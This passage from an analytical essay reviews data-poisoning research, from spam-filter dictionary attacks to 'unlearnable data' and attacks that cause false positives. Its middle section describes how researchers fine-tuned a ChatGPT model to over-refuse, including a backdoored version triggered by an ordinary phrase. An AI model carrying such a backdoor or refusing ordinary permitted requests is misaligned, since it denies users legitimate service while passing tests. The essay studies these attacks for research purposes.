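In this literature the "attacker" owns the data and the "victim" is someone who uses it without permission. The comparison with the dictionary attack shows how far the term has moved:

| | Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Unlearnable data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A spammer or a business rival | The person who publishes the data |
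| Method | Adds new messages to the training data | Slightly alters existing images |
| Share of training data affected | 1% in the main experiment | Usually 100% |
| Victim | A user who loses legitimate mail | Someone who trains a model on the images |
| What becomes unavailable | The filter, or the mail it blocks | The data, as training material |

Yu and Sakuma treat availability attacks and indiscriminate poisoning as separate categories. In their scheme, an availability attack changes existing examples in ways a person can't see and adds no new ones. By that definition, the dictionary attack isn't one. Huang and colleagues use the term "data availability attack", which is clearer because the attack makes data, rather than a service, unavailable.

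The change also affects the counts, because *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists 13 indiscriminate attacks after 2013, and three of them slightly alter the whole training set instead of adding a few bad examples. One of them, by Fowl and others in 2021, has "Preventing unauthorized use of proprietary data" in its title. Cinà and colleagues rightly object that an outsider could rarely control so much of the training data, but someone who publishes the entire collection could. Without these three papers, ten remain, or 1.25 a year, which is almost exactly the rate from 2006 to 2010. Searching for "availability attack" would give an even more misleading count, because it would include the papers on data protection and miss much of the work on filters.

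### Was the neglect a mistake?

Zhang and colleagues called false positives in guardrails an "overlooked threat", because nearly all the work on attacking these systems concerned jailbreaks. Their strongest evidence is that they could easily get safe requests blocked by adding text. They also tried poisoning, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a ChatGPT model on 20 examples in which the assistant refuses a safe request. The model then refused 78% of ordinary requests.

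Anyone who tried that model would notice the problem within minutes, so the validation argument works here. But Zhang and colleagues also designed a version with a backdoor, which refuses requests only when they contain a trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase like "follow the instructions", so it could sit in a template without attracting attention. This model could pass an accuracy test and still deny service to everyone who uses the template. In both versions the attacker has to control the fine-tuning, for instance by persuading a company to download a malicious dataset.

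One could argue that researchers were right to concentrate on failures that nobody would otherwise find, because conspicuous failures are easier to repair. If a filter suddenly blocks a third of legitimate mail, its owner can restore last week's version, whereas a backdoor may go unnoticed for years. Microsoft corrected the false detections of March 2013 within eight hours.

The reply is reasonable for indiscriminate attacks, as long as the owner identifies the cause. But an owner who blames the settings, or decides that the filter was never any good, may switch it off instead of repairing it, which is what the spammer wants.

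The reply fails for narrow attacks, which users may not notice. If a user receives 50 legitimate messages a day, the stronger dictionary attack would misclassify about 18 of them, and the user would probably notice on the first day. But a focused attack might block a single bid that the user wasn't expecting, and the bidder would assume that the user wasn't interested.

Research on targeted poisoning mostly tested whether an attacker could get one chosen image misclassified, so it largely missed such cases. Cinà and colleagues classify all targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity, on the grounds that the system continues to work for legitimate users. But those users would include the supplier whose promotions disappear in their opening example, and that supplier would probably say the system doesn't work.

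The closest later work is a 2021 paper by Jagielski and others on attacks against a subpopulation, such as inputs that share certain features. For a spam filter, this could be all the mail from one customer. They also proved that defending against poisoning that affects only a fraction of the data is impossible in some cases. Cinà and colleagues said they knew of no other impossibility result of this kind. The reason is probably similar to the one behind the Kearns and Li bound, where two different situations produce the same training data.

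Researchers lost little by neglecting indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers, which have no users to drive away. Neglecting narrow false positives is harder to defend, because the victim can't count on the filter's owner to notice the attack. Some researchers are returning to false positives, at least in guardrails. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, an August 2026 paper in Waseda University's list, is about attacks that make text-and-image guardrails reject safe inputs.
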